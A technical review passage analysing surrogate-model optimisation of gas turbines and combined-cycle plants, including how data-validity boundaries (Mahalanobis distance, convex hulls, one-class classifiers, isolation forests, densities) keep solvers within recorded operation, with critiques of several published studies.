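The team set a target output of 390 MW and solved the problem twice from the same starting points, once with only box bounds and once with an added constraint that keeps the solution consistent with the pattern in the records. With the constraint, the solver returned a fuel flow of 47.4 lb/s, an efficiency of 43.02% and a heat rate of 8,447 kJ/kWh. The efficiency and heat rate are close to the best on record, 42.97% and 8,377 kJ/kWh.

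Without it, the predicted efficiency was 47.80% and the heat rate 6,793 kJ/kWh. The fuel flow was 28.56 lb/s, the lowest in the records. The turbine had burned that little fuel only near the bottom of its load range, but the networks predicted about twice as much power as it had produced there.

The error occurred at other loads too. Ashraf and colleagues raised the power target from 185 to 395 MW in steps of 15 MW, at three outdoor temperatures. Without the constraint, the solver kept the fuel flow at 28.56 lb/s for almost every target. The curves for pressure, efficiency and heat rate still rose or fell smoothly with load, so they would have looked plausible to anyone who did not check their values against the records.

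The likely explanation is the same as for the two pumps. Fuel flow and compressor pressure rise together in the records, so a network can predict power very accurately from the pressure while relying little on the fuel. The team used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, and found that the compressor's outlet pressure and temperature mattered most to the power network. Fuel flow was among the top two inputs only for efficiency and heat rate. The solver could therefore meet the power target with a high pressure and then cut the fuel to improve the predicted efficiency and heat rate. The SHAP results describe the networks on recorded rows, so they are only indirect evidence of how the networks behave elsewhere, but this explanation fits the stuck fuel flow well.

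### Three efficiencies for one operating point

Ashraf and colleagues identified the bad optimum by comparing it with the recorded ranges and plotting it against the data. A simpler check, which they do not make, needs only the networks' own outputs. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kJ, so

efficiency = 3,600 / heat rate.

The turbine's records fit this relation. The lowest heat rate, 8,377 kJ/kWh, gives 42.97%, which equals the highest recorded efficiency. The highest heat rate, 11,022 kJ/kWh, gives 32.66%, against a lowest recorded efficiency of 32.69%. Efficiency and heat rate are therefore the same quantity in two forms, but the objective includes them as separate goals. The training does not require the two separate networks to satisfy the relation.

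Fuel flow gives a third estimate. At a fixed power, efficiency is inversely proportional to the fuel burned, provided the gas has the same heat content. Taking the constrained solution as the reference, the unconstrained fuel flow implies

43.02% × 47.4 / 28.56 ≈ 71%.

| Efficiency at 390 MW | Box bounds alone | With the data constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the efficiency network | 47.8% | 43.0% |
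| Implied by the heat-rate network | 53.0% | 42.6% |
| Implied by the fuel flow | 71% | 43.0% (reference) |

The first two figures differ by 0.4 points at the constrained optimum, which is about the efficiency network's test error. They differ by 5.2 points at the other optimum, 13 times that error, and the fuel flow there is inconsistent with both. The 71% figure is far above even the 59.5% that *Neural Network-enabled Domain-consistent Robust Optimisation for Global CO2 Reduction Potential* lists as the best recorded efficiency for a whole plant with two such gas turbines and a steam turbine that recovers their exhaust heat.

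An engineer could run this check automatically on every solution with almost no extra computation, but it would only detect the error, not correct it. Replacing the efficiency network with the exact formula, power divided by the heat in the fuel, would make the outputs agree. The power network would still be wrong about the fuel, however, and the solver could still pick the lowest fuel flow and return an efficiency of 71%. Separate networks can also agree and still be inaccurate, because they were fitted to the same records and can share the same errors.

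Optimising with only box bounds does not always give such an absurd result. Ashraf, Jamil and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Robust Operation-Optimization of Gas Turbine System*, earlier optimised a turbine of this kind with eight inputs and no constraint on their combinations. For a load of 390 to 395 MW they obtained an efficiency of 42.87% and a heat rate of 8,428 kJ/kWh, which agree with each other and lie within the ranges recorded in the later paper. Different networks, targets or starting points might explain the better result. However, they do not report the fuel flow for this solution, and inputs that are inconsistent with each other can still produce a believable efficiency.

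### Deriving the Mahalanobis constraint

The constraint that rescued the July 2025 solution is a cap on the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the data. For a single variable, the natural measure of how unusual a value is would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several variables, consider any weighted combination of them, such as pressure minus twice the fuel flow. With weights a, the combination departs from its own mean by

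aᵀ(x − μ) / √(aᵀΣa)

standard deviations. Here μ is the vector of means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains each variable's variance and each pair's covariance. The Mahalanobis distance is the largest departure that any choice of weights can produce. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives that maximum directly:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Ashraf and colleagues require d(x)² ≤ τ², where τ is a tolerance that the user sets.

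With two variables the formula is easy to work by hand. Let z₁ and z₂ be their departures from the mean in standard deviations, and let r be their correlation. Then

d² = (z₁ + z₂)² / (2(1 + r)) + (z₁ − z₂)² / (2(1 − r)).

The first term measures movement along the usual trend, in which both variables rise together. The second measures movement across that trend, and its denominator is very small when r is close to 1.

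Suppose the correlation between compressor pressure and fuel flow is 0.98. In the records, pressure averages 248 psi with a standard deviation of 36.8, and fuel flow averages 39 lb/s with a standard deviation of 5.65. A pressure of 305 psi, which is plausible for 390 MW, is 1.55 standard deviations above average. The constrained fuel flow of 47.4 lb/s is 1.49 standard deviations above average, and the unconstrained fuel flow of 28.56 lb/s is 1.85 below.

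- With 47.4 lb/s, d² = 3.04²/3.96 + 0.06²/0.04 = 2.42, so d is about 1.6.
- With 28.56 lb/s, d² = 0.30²/3.96 + 3.40²/0.04 = 289, so d is 17.

An ordinary straight-line distance in standard deviations would be 2.1 for the first point and 2.4 for the second, which hardly separates them.

The points with d ≤ τ form an ellipse, which in this example extends 1.41τ standard deviations from the centre along the trend and 0.14τ across it. With nine inputs the region is an ellipsoid whose axes follow the directions in which the data vary together. Unlike the coal study's cap on the gap between scaled variables, this region has slopes and widths estimated from the records, and it also covers weakly correlated inputs. Changing the inputs' units doesn't affect the distance, because the means and covariances change to match.

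A single ellipsoid suits data that form one cluster. An ellipsoid around two separate clusters also contains the gap between them, and other boundary shapes can follow such data more closely. Fayaz and colleagues, who also used Mahalanobis distances as penalties in their kiln work, point out that their correlation matrix pools several operating regimes.

If two inputs move in perfect step, Σ has no inverse. *Two-stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems* (2026) writes the distance with a pseudo-inverse, which always exists and equals the ordinary inverse whenever there is one. But a pseudo-inverse gives no weight to directions in which the data never vary. Suppose the two pumps that always ran together had an average output of one half each. Running one pump full on with the other off would be the worst setting in the box, yet its distance would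 be exactly zero, the same as that of the average setting, so the constraint would allow it. Adding a small amount to every variance avoids this, as does an equation that ties the two inputs together.

### What a tolerance of 0.9 can mean

For the run at 390 MW, Ashraf and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.9. This value cannot be in standard deviations, although they explain that a distance of 1 means one standard deviation from the mean.

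If nine inputs followed a joint normal distribution, only about 0.02% of the data would lie within a distance of 0.9 from the centre. A data set of several hundred rows would probably have none that close. High load is also too far from the centre. Power in the records averages 297 MW with a standard deviation of 59.3 MW, so 390 MW is 1.57 standard deviations above average. If power were a linear function of the inputs, a tolerance of 0.9 would limit the turbine to about 350 MW.

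The Mahalanobis distance is the largest departure from the mean, in standard deviations, of any weighted combination of the inputs, so it cannot be smaller than the departure of a single input. The returned fuel flow of 47.4 lb/s is 1.49 standard deviations above its mean, so the solution's distance is at least 1.49. Under the formula as printed, the published optimum therefore violates the constraint, and this result does not depend on any assumption about linearity or normal distributions.

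The tolerance must therefore be on some other scale, which the paper does not specify. *Data-driven Bi-level Optimization of Thermal Power Systems with embedded Artificial Neural Networks* (Ansar, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with three of the same researchers, uses the same constraint but defines τ by a percentile of the recorded distances, with values from 75% to 95%. If 0.9 means the 90th percentile, the limit for nine normally distributed inputs is a distance of about 3.8, and 390 MW is well within that limit. This is only a guess about the July paper, but an engineer who copied 0.9 literally would get an optimiser that could not reach full load.

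Process monitoring has clearer conventions. *Learning, fast and slow*, a 2025 paper on updating models as operating conditions change, explains that engineers can take the limit from a chi-squared or F distribution or from percentiles of the data. The paper states that it uses the 99.73rd percentile. Reporting the share of recorded rows inside the limit would remove the ambiguity for optimisation as well.

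A limit of 3.8 also leaves the solver more room than the percentile suggests. Ordinary rows reach that distance by deviating modestly in many directions, while a solver can deviate entirely in the one direction that improves its objective. Suppose that, at given values of the other eight inputs, the recorded fuel flow has a standard deviation of 1%. At 390 MW the load accounts for about 1.57 of the distance, and because the squares add, up to 3.5 remains for the fuel. The solver could then enter 3.5% less fuel than the turbine needs and raise the implied efficiency from 43.0% to 44.6%. The coal study's cap had the same weakness.

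### Asking for more power than the networks had seen

Ashraf and colleagues also tested whether the constraint would let networks predict beyond their training data. They set aside every row above 380 MW, trained new networks on the rest, and asked the solver for inputs that would produce 385, 390 and 395 MW. They raised the upper bounds on the inputs to 1.8, on a scale where the training data ran from 0 to 1, so the solver could choose inputs far outside the training range, where the networks' predictions could be wrong.

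With the constraint, the solver raised the fuel flow and compressor pressure beyond the training range, and its results were close to the rows the team had set aside. It again chose combinations outside the pattern of the data when it ran without the constraint. The constrained results also roughly pass the consistency check, since their heat rates of about 8,510 kJ/kWh imply an efficiency of 42.3% and the efficiency network gave between 42.78% and 42.90%. The gap is slightly larger than the network's test error of 0.46 points.

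The constraint succeeded here, but the test was easier than it sounds. The team tuned the tolerance separately for each target, to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.6, until the solution met the power target and fell inside ellipses drawn around the data. Those solutions were outside the training range but inside the ellipses, so the ellipses apparently included the held-out rows. An engineer pushing a plant beyond its recorded operation would have no such rows to tune against. The step was also small, reaching only 15 MW beyond a training range 195 MW wide, and it was in the direction in which the main variables had already been rising together.

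The 380 MW limit was the researchers' cut-off, and the turbine had already run at 395 MW, its stated capacity. Yet the abstract of the journal version, *Domain-informed operation excellence of gas turbine system with machine learning*, describes the result as reaching beyond the turbine's design limit. Running a turbine past its true design limit raises questions about blade temperatures and mechanical stress that cannot be answered from these nine inputs.

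### Why noise on the inputs does not reveal a wrong model

The paper's other safeguard is a robustness test. The team added small random errors to the optimal inputs, with a spread of 1% of each variable's standard deviation. They ran 1,000 perturbed points through the networks in each of 50 rounds. For a solution at 305 MW, one round gave an efficiency of 40.99 ± 0.16% and a heat rate of 8,820 ± 33 kJ/kWh. The team concluded from these narrow intervals that the solution was robust.

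In the extrapolation runs, with 1.2% noise, they applied the same test to the optima found without the Mahalanobis constraint. These optima had efficiencies and heat rates well outside the turbine's operating range, but their intervals were only slightly wider. The efficiency interval grew from 0.16–0.17 points to 0.22–0.23, and the heat-rate interval from 36–40 kJ/kWh to 41–42. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that networks are more sensitive far from their training data. That may be so, but the increase is too small to be a reason for rejecting a solution. At 390 MW in the main runs, the efficiency predicted without the constraint was 4.8 points above the highest ever recorded.

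The test could not have done much better, for a simple reason. Write the network's prediction as the true value plus an error, f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x). Adding a small disturbance δ to the inputs changes the prediction by approximately

f̂(x + δ) − f̂(x) ≈ ∇f̂(x)ᵀδ.

Only the slope of the prediction appears on the right-hand side. If the prediction is off by the same 5 points at the optimum and everywhere near it, the error cancels out of the difference. The interval therefore measures how steep the model is rather than how accurate it is, since a badly wrong model can still be quite flat.

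For example, the absurd pump model, y = 3x₁ − x₂, predicts a flow of 3 at its optimum, where the true flow is 1, yet independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each pump gives a 95% interval of about ±0.06. Boosted trees can give an even narrower interval, because small disturbances within a flat outermost leaf do not change the prediction.

If the model is accurate, a perturbation test indicates whether ordinary sensor errors and imperfect control would spoil the expected result. Finding errors in the model itself requires information from outside it, such as a physical identity or a measurement from the plant.

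### From one turbine to a 1,180 MW plant

*Neural Network-enabled Domain-consistent Robust Optimisation for Global CO2 Reduction Potential*, from October 2025, applied the method to a whole combined-cycle plant with two gas turbines and a steam turbine that runs on their exhaust heat. The data were 577 fifteen-minute averages, equivalent to six days of continuous operation. The study used an interior-point solver, another method that follows derivatives, with power targets of 950 and 1,090 MW. Without the Mahalanobis constraint, efficiency and heat rate again fell outside their normal ranges, and at 950 MW the fuel flow and compressor pressure of the first gas turbine did not match any recorded operation.

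The optimisation had two stages. The plant-level networks take the turbines' powers, heat rates and efficiencies as inputs, so the solver first chose values for those, and a second set of optimisations then looked for turbine settings that would produce them. Every decision variable in the first stage is therefore a result of running the plant. An operator can't set a gas turbine's efficiency directly, and the steam turbine's output depends on the exhaust it receives. One constraint compares the plant's power with the sum of the three turbines' outputs, allowing for the plant's own consumption. This is a rough version of the exact balances that Misener and Biegler recommend. Otherwise the first stage relies on the Mahalanobis constraint to keep the targets compatible.

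The robustness measure in this study is weaker than the interval in the July paper. It compares the average prediction under noise with the prediction at the optimum:

V = |average of f̂(x* + δ) − f̂(x*)| / |f̂(x*)|,

and accepts the solution if V is below 0.01. For a linear model the positive and negative disturbances cancel on average, so V is close to zero however steep the model is. The pump model would pass almost perfectly with a prediction three times the true flow.

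The abstract reports a "verified" mean efficiency gain of 0.76 percentage points. The team verified it against records, not in a live run. According to the slides for the same study, they estimated the improvement from historical operating data. The optimised efficiencies matched plant data at the two loads to within 0.1%, which is good evidence that the plant can operate as the solutions describe. It also suggests that the plant had already done so, and that the gain is the difference between its better and its more typical hours at the same power.

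Such a gap may well be worth closing, and it is about 2.6 times the plant-level efficiency network's test error of 0.29 points. But the better hours may have been due to cooler air, cleaner equipment or different gas, which no optimiser can reproduce. An alternating trial like the one the coal plant needed would show whether the setpoints or these conditions explain the gap.

The study then extends the gain to the world's gas plants and estimates a saving of 26 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Its formula requires the relative improvement in efficiency, but the total appears to use 0.0076, which is the absolute gain of 0.76 percentage points. At this plant's average efficiency of 56.6%, that gain is a relative improvement of 1.3%, so the saving would be larger than stated if the gain were real and carried over to other plants. The comparison with records cannot establish either condition.

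### The highest power at the lowest heat rate

In February 2026, Ansar and colleagues returned to the 395 MW turbine with a two-level problem. The upper level maximises power among the solutions of the lower level, which minimises the heat rate within the Mahalanobis limit. Solving one optimisation inside another is slow, so they replaced the lower level with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. These conditions hold at a minimum, where the slope of the heat rate must be zero unless a constraint blocks further improvement. This left a single problem, which the solver IPOPT solved in about a second or less.

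The best solution Ansar and colleagues found has a predicted output of 402 MW and a predicted heat rate of 8,159 kJ/kWh, although the abstract gives the heat rate as 7,542. Both heat rates are below the lowest on record, 8,377 kJ/kWh, and the turbine had never exceeded 395 MW. The Mahalanobis constraint was active in all these runs, yet all ten solutions that the solver reported as optimal had a lower heat rate than any on record. The best is 218 kJ/kWh below the record, which is less than the heat-rate network's test error of 228. A solver that minimises the predicted heat rate will readily find a point where the network underestimates it by that much, even among familiar operating points. Ansar and colleagues calculated these results on the networks and report no live run.

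The formulation also has problems. The lower-level equations cover all nine inputs, including the six that the upper level is supposed to control. This leaves the upper level little to do except choose among points where the heat rate has stopped improving. The results are consistent with this, since the heat rate of the successful runs falls steadily from 8,265 to 8,159 kJ/kWh as the tolerance rises from 75% to 89%, while the power varies between 381 and 402 MW with no pattern. The solver also failed in 11 of the 21 runs, including every run from 90% upwards. The lower-level problem always has a minimum, because the heat-rate network is continuous and the permitted region is bounded, so the failures probably come from numerical trouble in the solver rather than from the turbine.

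The July 2025 paper kept the weather near its average, but the two-level version treats outdoor temperature, pressure and humidity as decision variables that can take any value in their recorded ranges, subject to the Mahalanobis limit. Part of the predicted 402 MW may therefore come from weather values the solver chose.

The same happens in a further calculation, which finds the largest region around a solution where the predicted efficiency stays above a chosen floor. Its disturbances follow the correlations in the data, which is better than using independent noise, but every efficiency value still comes from the networks. For a floor of 38%, the published operating range takes the outdoor temperature from 29.6 to 25.1 °C, although an operator cannot set it. The range for the air leaving the compressor extends down to 783 °F, below the minimum of 813 °F in the turbine's records.

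## An engine design problem and the ways to draw a boundary around the data

The Mahalanobis limit on the gas turbine is one of several ways to keep a solver near the records. In 2021, *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* applied a different method to a car engine. Its surrogate, a neural network that replaces a slow physics simulation, predicts nitrogen oxide, carbon monoxide and torque from the fuel injected each second, the engine speed and the compression ratio. The training data cover 64 trips of 1,500 seconds each. For a new trip of the same length, the solver chooses one compression ratio, plus a fuel rate and an engine speed for every second, which makes 3,001 decision variables. It minimises a weighted sum of the two pollutants while delivering at least the torque the trip requires.

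With box bounds and a network with one hidden layer of 16 nodes, the solver returned combinations of fuel and speed that no trip had contained, which produced the negative emissions. The researchers then added a convex hull constraint, which limits the inputs to the smallest convex region containing all the training points. The solutions stayed among the data and resembled recorded driving.

The paper warns that the engine's true optimum may lie far from the data, where the hull would exclude it. Finding it would mean repeatedly optimising over the network, simulating the solution and adding the result to the training data. This is practical with a simulator, but on a plant each repetition would require a trial on the running equipment.

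The hull also constrains each second separately. The problem as written doesn't limit how much speed or fuel may change from one second to the next, so every point can be inside the hull even if the sequence contains jumps that no engine could make.

### The convex hull and the gap between two operating modes

A hull, like the other boundaries in this section, defines a validity domain, a fixed region outside which the surrogate is not to be used. A point x is in the hull if it is a weighted average of recorded rows:

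x = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1 and every wᵢ ≥ 0.

These constraints are linear, so solvers handle them well, but they add one weight variable for each row of data. A year of minute-by-minute records adds about half a million.

Suppose a plant runs either at low load or at high load. Two scaled variables, say steam pressure and air flow, fill a disc of radius 1.5 around (−2.5, −2.5) in the first mode and an equal disc around (2.5, 2.5) in the second. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) includes this pattern among the synthetic data sets used to test a new way of drawing boundaries. The two discs have a total area of 14.1. The hull around them has an area of 28.3, so half of it is empty. The point (0, 0) is in the hull because it is the average of the two centres, although the nearest recorded operating point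 is about 2 units away. If the plant changes mode by starting a second turbine, there may be no steady state at (0, 0) at all. The Mahalanobis ellipsoid is even worse here, because (0, 0) is the mean of the data and so has a distance of zero, the lowest possible.

A single faulty reading can stretch the hull a long way. The hull also excludes every good operating point just beyond the edge of the records, even those the plant could easily hold.

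Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026), in *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, reduce both the computation and the gap by drawing a hull around only the rows nearest the current point. They fit a simple local model to those rows, let the solver move within their hull, and repeat from the new point. In their small example, the three steps used 66, 30 and 30 rows. The solution still broke the true constraint, but by less each time (0.141, then 0.032, then 0.020). With two separate modes, a local hull would usually stay inside one of them. The solver could not then cross to the other, so an engineer would have to start it once in each.

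### One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary from examples of normal operation only. It puts a smooth bump on some of the recorded rows and admits a point where the bumps add up to enough:

Σ αⱼ exp(−γ‖xⱼ − x‖²) ≥ ρ.

Training sets the weights αⱼ and the level ρ. Only rows on or outside the boundary get a positive weight, and these are the support vectors. The engineer chooses γ, which controls the width of the bumps, and ν, which caps the share of training rows left outside.

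With suitable settings, this boundary follows each of the two discs and excludes the gap. If γ is too small, the bumps are wide and fill the gap, and if it is too large, the boundary encloses only a small region around each row and excludes ordinary operation between rows. (The text of the 2020 paper by Schweidtmann and colleagues reverses the effect of γ, but its formula is the one above.) The classifier is also designed to drop thinly populated regions, which protects against faulty readings but can exclude rare, legitimate operation.

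The constraint is not convex, so a global solver can take a long time. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, ran ten instances with four variables and a linear surrogate. The solver BARON used almost the full hour on each and proved optimality for only two.

Schweidtmann and colleagues had found a way to solve such problems much faster. The usual full-space formulation gives the solver an extra variable for each squared distance and each bump, so 67 support vectors add 134 variables. A global solver splits the ranges of its variables, and its worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The reduced-space formulation substitutes all the intermediate equations into one function, leaving only the original inputs as variables, two in these tests.

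With MAiNGO, the group's own solver, the reduced-space formulation was 583 to more than 3,226 times faster than the full-space one. The top figure is the best of eight cases, and it is a lower bound because the full-space run stopped at its 1,000-second limit, while the reduced-space run took 0.31 seconds. The gain comes partly from reformulating the classifier and partly from reformulating the neural network. With BARON, the speed-up was only about 5 to 22 times, so most of the benefit depends on how the solver builds its bounds.

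### Isolation forests

An isolation forest consists of random trees. Each tree picks a variable at random, cuts the rows at a random value, and repeats this within each part. A row in a sparse region is soon alone, while a row in a crowd takes many cuts to separate. The depth of a point's leaf therefore indicates how ordinary the point is. Shi and colleagues turn this into the constraint

depthₜ(x) > d for every tree t.

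The more usual rule, which *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) applies to explanations of classifier decisions, uses the average depth over all the trees.

Cuts along single variables can miss a point that mixes values from two operating modes, which is the kind of point the coal plant's solver returned. In the two-mode example, the point (−2.5, 2.5) combines the steam pressure of low load with the air flow of high load. If the first cut is at a pressure of 0, the point goes with the low-load rows. In the usual implementation, later cuts fall within the range of those rows, whose air flow never exceeds −1. No cut can then separate the point from a recorded row at the top edge of the low-load disc, so both end in the same leaf, at the same depth. Requiring a deep leaf in every tree helps, since a single tree can then reject the point.

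Each leaf needs a yes-or-no variable in the optimisation problem. Shi and colleagues still found the method fast, solving most four-variable instances within two seconds. It was slower in Zhu and Burer's *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2025), where setting up the problem took a median of about 40 seconds, compared with about a second or less for a hull. On one problem with five or ten variables, the runs took hours, so Zhu and Burer left the method out.

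### Distances and densities

A more direct approach limits the distance to the nearest rows. Shi and colleagues require

(1/K) × (sum of the distances from x to its K nearest rows) ≤ τ,

where each distance adds up the differences in all the scaled variables. They used K = 1 and a limit of 0.1 per variable. With eight variables the total allowance is 0.8, and nothing stops the solver from spending all of it on one of them. It could move the fuel flow by 80% of its range and leave the other seven variables exactly as recorded. The rule also admits the surroundings of every faulty reading. It needs at least one yes-or-no variable per row, so Shi and colleagues used only the tenth of the rows with the best outcomes.

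Adding the distance to the objective as a penalty avoids a hard limit, but then a large enough model error can outweigh the penalty.

Density estimates take account of how many rows are nearby. A kernel density estimate places the same bump on all N rows and requires

(1/N) Σ K(x − xᵢ) ≥ c.

The result depends heavily on the width of the bumps. For data spread evenly over the two discs, Gaussian bumps with a standard deviation of 0.5 give a density of practically zero at (0, 0). With a standard deviation of 3, the density there is about 15% higher than at the outer edge of either disc, so any threshold that includes all of the real operation also includes the middle of the gap. The computation is similar to that of the one-class classifier, except that every row contributes a term, not just the support vectors.

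Recent work also learns the density with generative models. A normalizing flow is an invertible function f, usually a neural network, that maps the data to a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. The density of a point is then

p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) × |det J(x)|,

where p_Z is the simple density and the determinant of the Jacobian J corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space near x. *DiCoFlex* (2025) uses a flow to find plausible changes to an input that would alter a classifier's decision. It prefers flows to kernel estimates for data with many variables, and to diffusion models because a flow gives the density exactly. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a flow on permitted actions and lets the learning program choose the flow's input, so that the output is a permitted action.

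Both uses would carry over to setpoints in principle, but a plant with two operating modes is difficult to handle. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) notes that flows can be too restrictive for complex distributions with several modes. A continuous, invertible function cannot split a single Gaussian into two separate pieces, so a flow of this kind leaves at least a thin bridge of density between the modes. A solver that exploits model errors may well return a setpoint on that bridge.

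### Looking for holes before choosing a boundary

An engineer can see a gap in two-dimensional data but not in twenty-dimensional data, so Schweidtmann and colleagues test for gaps with persistent homology, a method from topology. It links every pair of rows closer together than a distance ε, then gradually increases ε. As ε grows, separate groups merge, and rings of linked rows appear and later fill in. Groups and rings that last over a long range of ε indicate real gaps and holes in the data.

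In the two-mode example, a thousand rows merge into two groups while ε is well below 1. The two groups stay separate until ε reaches 4.1, the width of the gap. The procedure uses a one-class classifier if the test finds separate groups or holes, and the hull otherwise.

The researchers tried both boundaries on eight two-dimensional data sets, with a neural network fitted to a known function. The table gives the network's error at the optimum the solver found.

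| Data set | Boundary the test selects | Error with hull | Error with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circles | Classifier | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box with a hole | Classifier | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | Classifier | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | Classifier | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Banana | Hull | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Box | Hull | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Oval | Hull | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | Hull | 0.05 | 0.05 |

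The test finds holes and separate groups, as designed. The banana-shaped data set has neither, so the procedure selects the convex hull, although the hull performed worse there than on any other data set. The paper acknowledges that persistent homology cannot distinguish convex from non-convex data in general. The hull also failed on the plain box, where noisy outliers had stretched the hull. The classifier was never much worse than the hull, and with the reduced-space formulation it took less than a second on all eight. On this evidence, the classifier is the better default for problems this small, whatever the topology of the data.

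The group also applied the procedure to records from a refinery unit in Italy that recovers sulphur from waste gas. The surrogates had about 9,000 training rows and 20 inputs, which were five gas and air flows, each at four moments. The test showed holes and a separate cluster in the data, so the group used the classifier. In 0.33 seconds, the solver chose a secondary air flow that gave almost exactly the desired ratio of two sulphur compounds. However, that air flow was the only decision variable, and the other 19 inputs were fixed at recorded values. The calculation was a single step on the surrogates, and the group did not try the result on the unit.

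### Why new points fall outside the hull in high dimensions

The hull often includes too much when there are two variables, but with many variables it excludes even ordinary operation. Zhu and Burer cite an argument by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that with 100 or more dimensions, a new sample almost surely lies outside the hull of the existing ones.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that N rows follow a normal distribution in n inputs, rescaled so that the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. A typical new row from the same distribution is about √n from the centre. Now measure all the recorded rows along the line from the centre to this new row. Their values in that one direction are ordinary standard normal numbers, and the largest of N such numbers is about √(2 ln N). If √n is larger than this, the new row is further out than every recorded row and must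 be outside the hull. That happens when

N < e^(n/2).

| Inputs | Rows below which a typical new row is outside the hull |
|---|---|
| 9 | 90 |
| 20 | 22,000 |
| 30 | 3.3 million |
| 100 | 5 × 10²¹ |

Thirty inputs would need more than six years of minute-by-minute records, and even that might not be enough, because a row can also be outside the hull in some other direction. Strong correlations between inputs do not help, because rescaling never changes which points are in a hull. Twenty inputs that mostly reflect the load still count as twenty, unless some are exact combinations of the others.

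Real records are not normally distributed, but the sulphur unit's 9,000 rows and 20 inputs are on the wrong side of this limit. The plant's present state could therefore already be outside the hull when a live optimiser applies the constraint. If most of the inputs are measurements that the optimiser cannot change, there may be no permitted setting. One remedy is to apply the hull only to the decision variables and the few measurements most closely tied to them. Another is to enlarge the hull by a fixed distance in every direction, which Zhu and Burer also tested.

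### Adding measured outputs to the hull

Zhu and Burer's main proposal makes the hull stricter in a different way. For each recorded row they append the measured values of any quantities the surrogate predicts, together with the objective value, and keep only the rows that satisfied the constraints. They then draw the hull in this larger space. If the surrogate f̂ predicts the objective itself, the conditions are

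x = Σ wᵢ xᵢ and f̂(x) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ,

with the same weights in both. The prediction at x must therefore be an average of measured results from rows whose inputs average to x.

In a small example from the paper, the true cost is (x − 1.75)², the records contain x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3, and the surrogate is the best-fitting straight line. With the ordinary hull, the solver returns x = 1, where the line predicts a cost of 0.09 and the true cost is 0.56. With the extended hull, it returns x = 1.375, where the line predicts 0.28 and the true cost is 0.14.

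The predicted result can therefore never be better than the best result on record. This rules out the engine's negative emissions, since nobody measures negative emissions, and the gas turbine's predicted heat rates below the lowest on record. The true result can still be better than any recorded one, even though the predicted result cannot. The extended hull is still convex, so it does not exclude the gap between two modes. It admits (0, 0) whenever the prediction there is a plausible average of the results in the two modes.

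Zhu and Burer ran 37,800 experiments on seven test functions with known optima. With rows spread evenly over the box, the extended hull cut the median prediction error at the optimum by 32% to 91% on six functions, compared with box bounds, and raised it by 2% on the seventh. The ordinary hull cut it by 0% to 39%. In direct comparisons, the extended hull had the smaller error in over 60% of experiments.

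### Comparing the boundaries

Shi and colleagues compared six boundaries on seven test functions with two to ten variables. For each boundary, they measured how much closer the true result came to the true optimum than it did with box bounds alone. Christensen and colleagues scored how well each boundary separates points inside a known region from points outside it, with 1 being a perfect score. Their figures are for 1,000 rows.

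| Boundary | Two modes | Banana | Five variables | Shortfall removed (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 44% |
| One-class classifier | 0.997 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 62% |
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 73% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 58% |
| Kernel density | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.69 | not tested |

The hull performs poorly throughout. The classifier did no better than the hull on this banana-shaped data set, although a classifier had followed the one used by Schweidtmann and colleagues well. The difference may come from the shapes of the two data sets or from the method of choosing γ, which also differed. A γ that made the bumps too wide to follow the curve would produce such a score.

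The isolation forest did best in optimisation, although it was mediocre at finding the boundary. The design of the experiment probably explains part of this. Shi and colleagues drew their rows from a normal distribution centred on the true optimum, so any constraint that pulls the solver towards the middle of the data also pulls it towards the optimum. The isolation forest still did best when they repeated the test without the rows near the optimum, but the remaining rows still surrounded it. Zhu and Burer's results fit this explanation. With evenly spread rows, the isolation forest's solutions were nearer the true optimum than the hull's on six of seven functions, but the predictions at those solutions were less accurate than the hull's on four. A plant that already runs against its limits is more likely to have its optimum at the edge of the data than in the middle.

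The evidence for using some boundary is much stronger than the evidence for any particular one. In Shi and colleagues' main test, optimising a neural network with only box bounds gave an average result worse than the best recorded row on six of the seven functions. With the isolation forest, the average was better than the best row on five. However, their networks explained less than half of the variation on test rows. The plant studies in this report use better models, so a boundary would have less room to improve the results.

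### Choosing the threshold and paying for it

All of these boundaries except the ordinary hull have a strictness setting, which studies often choose by rule of thumb. Shi and colleagues set the isolation forest's minimum depth at about half the average depth of the training rows. Such values do not transfer well. A threshold of 0.5 on Christensen and colleagues' own density-like score worked in two dimensions, but in five it accepted 86% of the test points that lay outside the true region.

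They describe a better method, which works for any score that is higher for more typical points:

1. Set aside N recorded rows before building the boundary.
2. Choose the share ε of ordinary operation that the boundary may exclude.
3. Calculate the scores of the N rows and sort them from lowest to highest.
4. Use the score in position ε(N + 1), rounded down, as the threshold.

With 999 rows and ε = 5%, the threshold is the 50th lowest score. A new row from the same operation then has at most a 5% chance of being excluded. In tests with targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, the actual exclusion rates were within about half a percentage point of the target.

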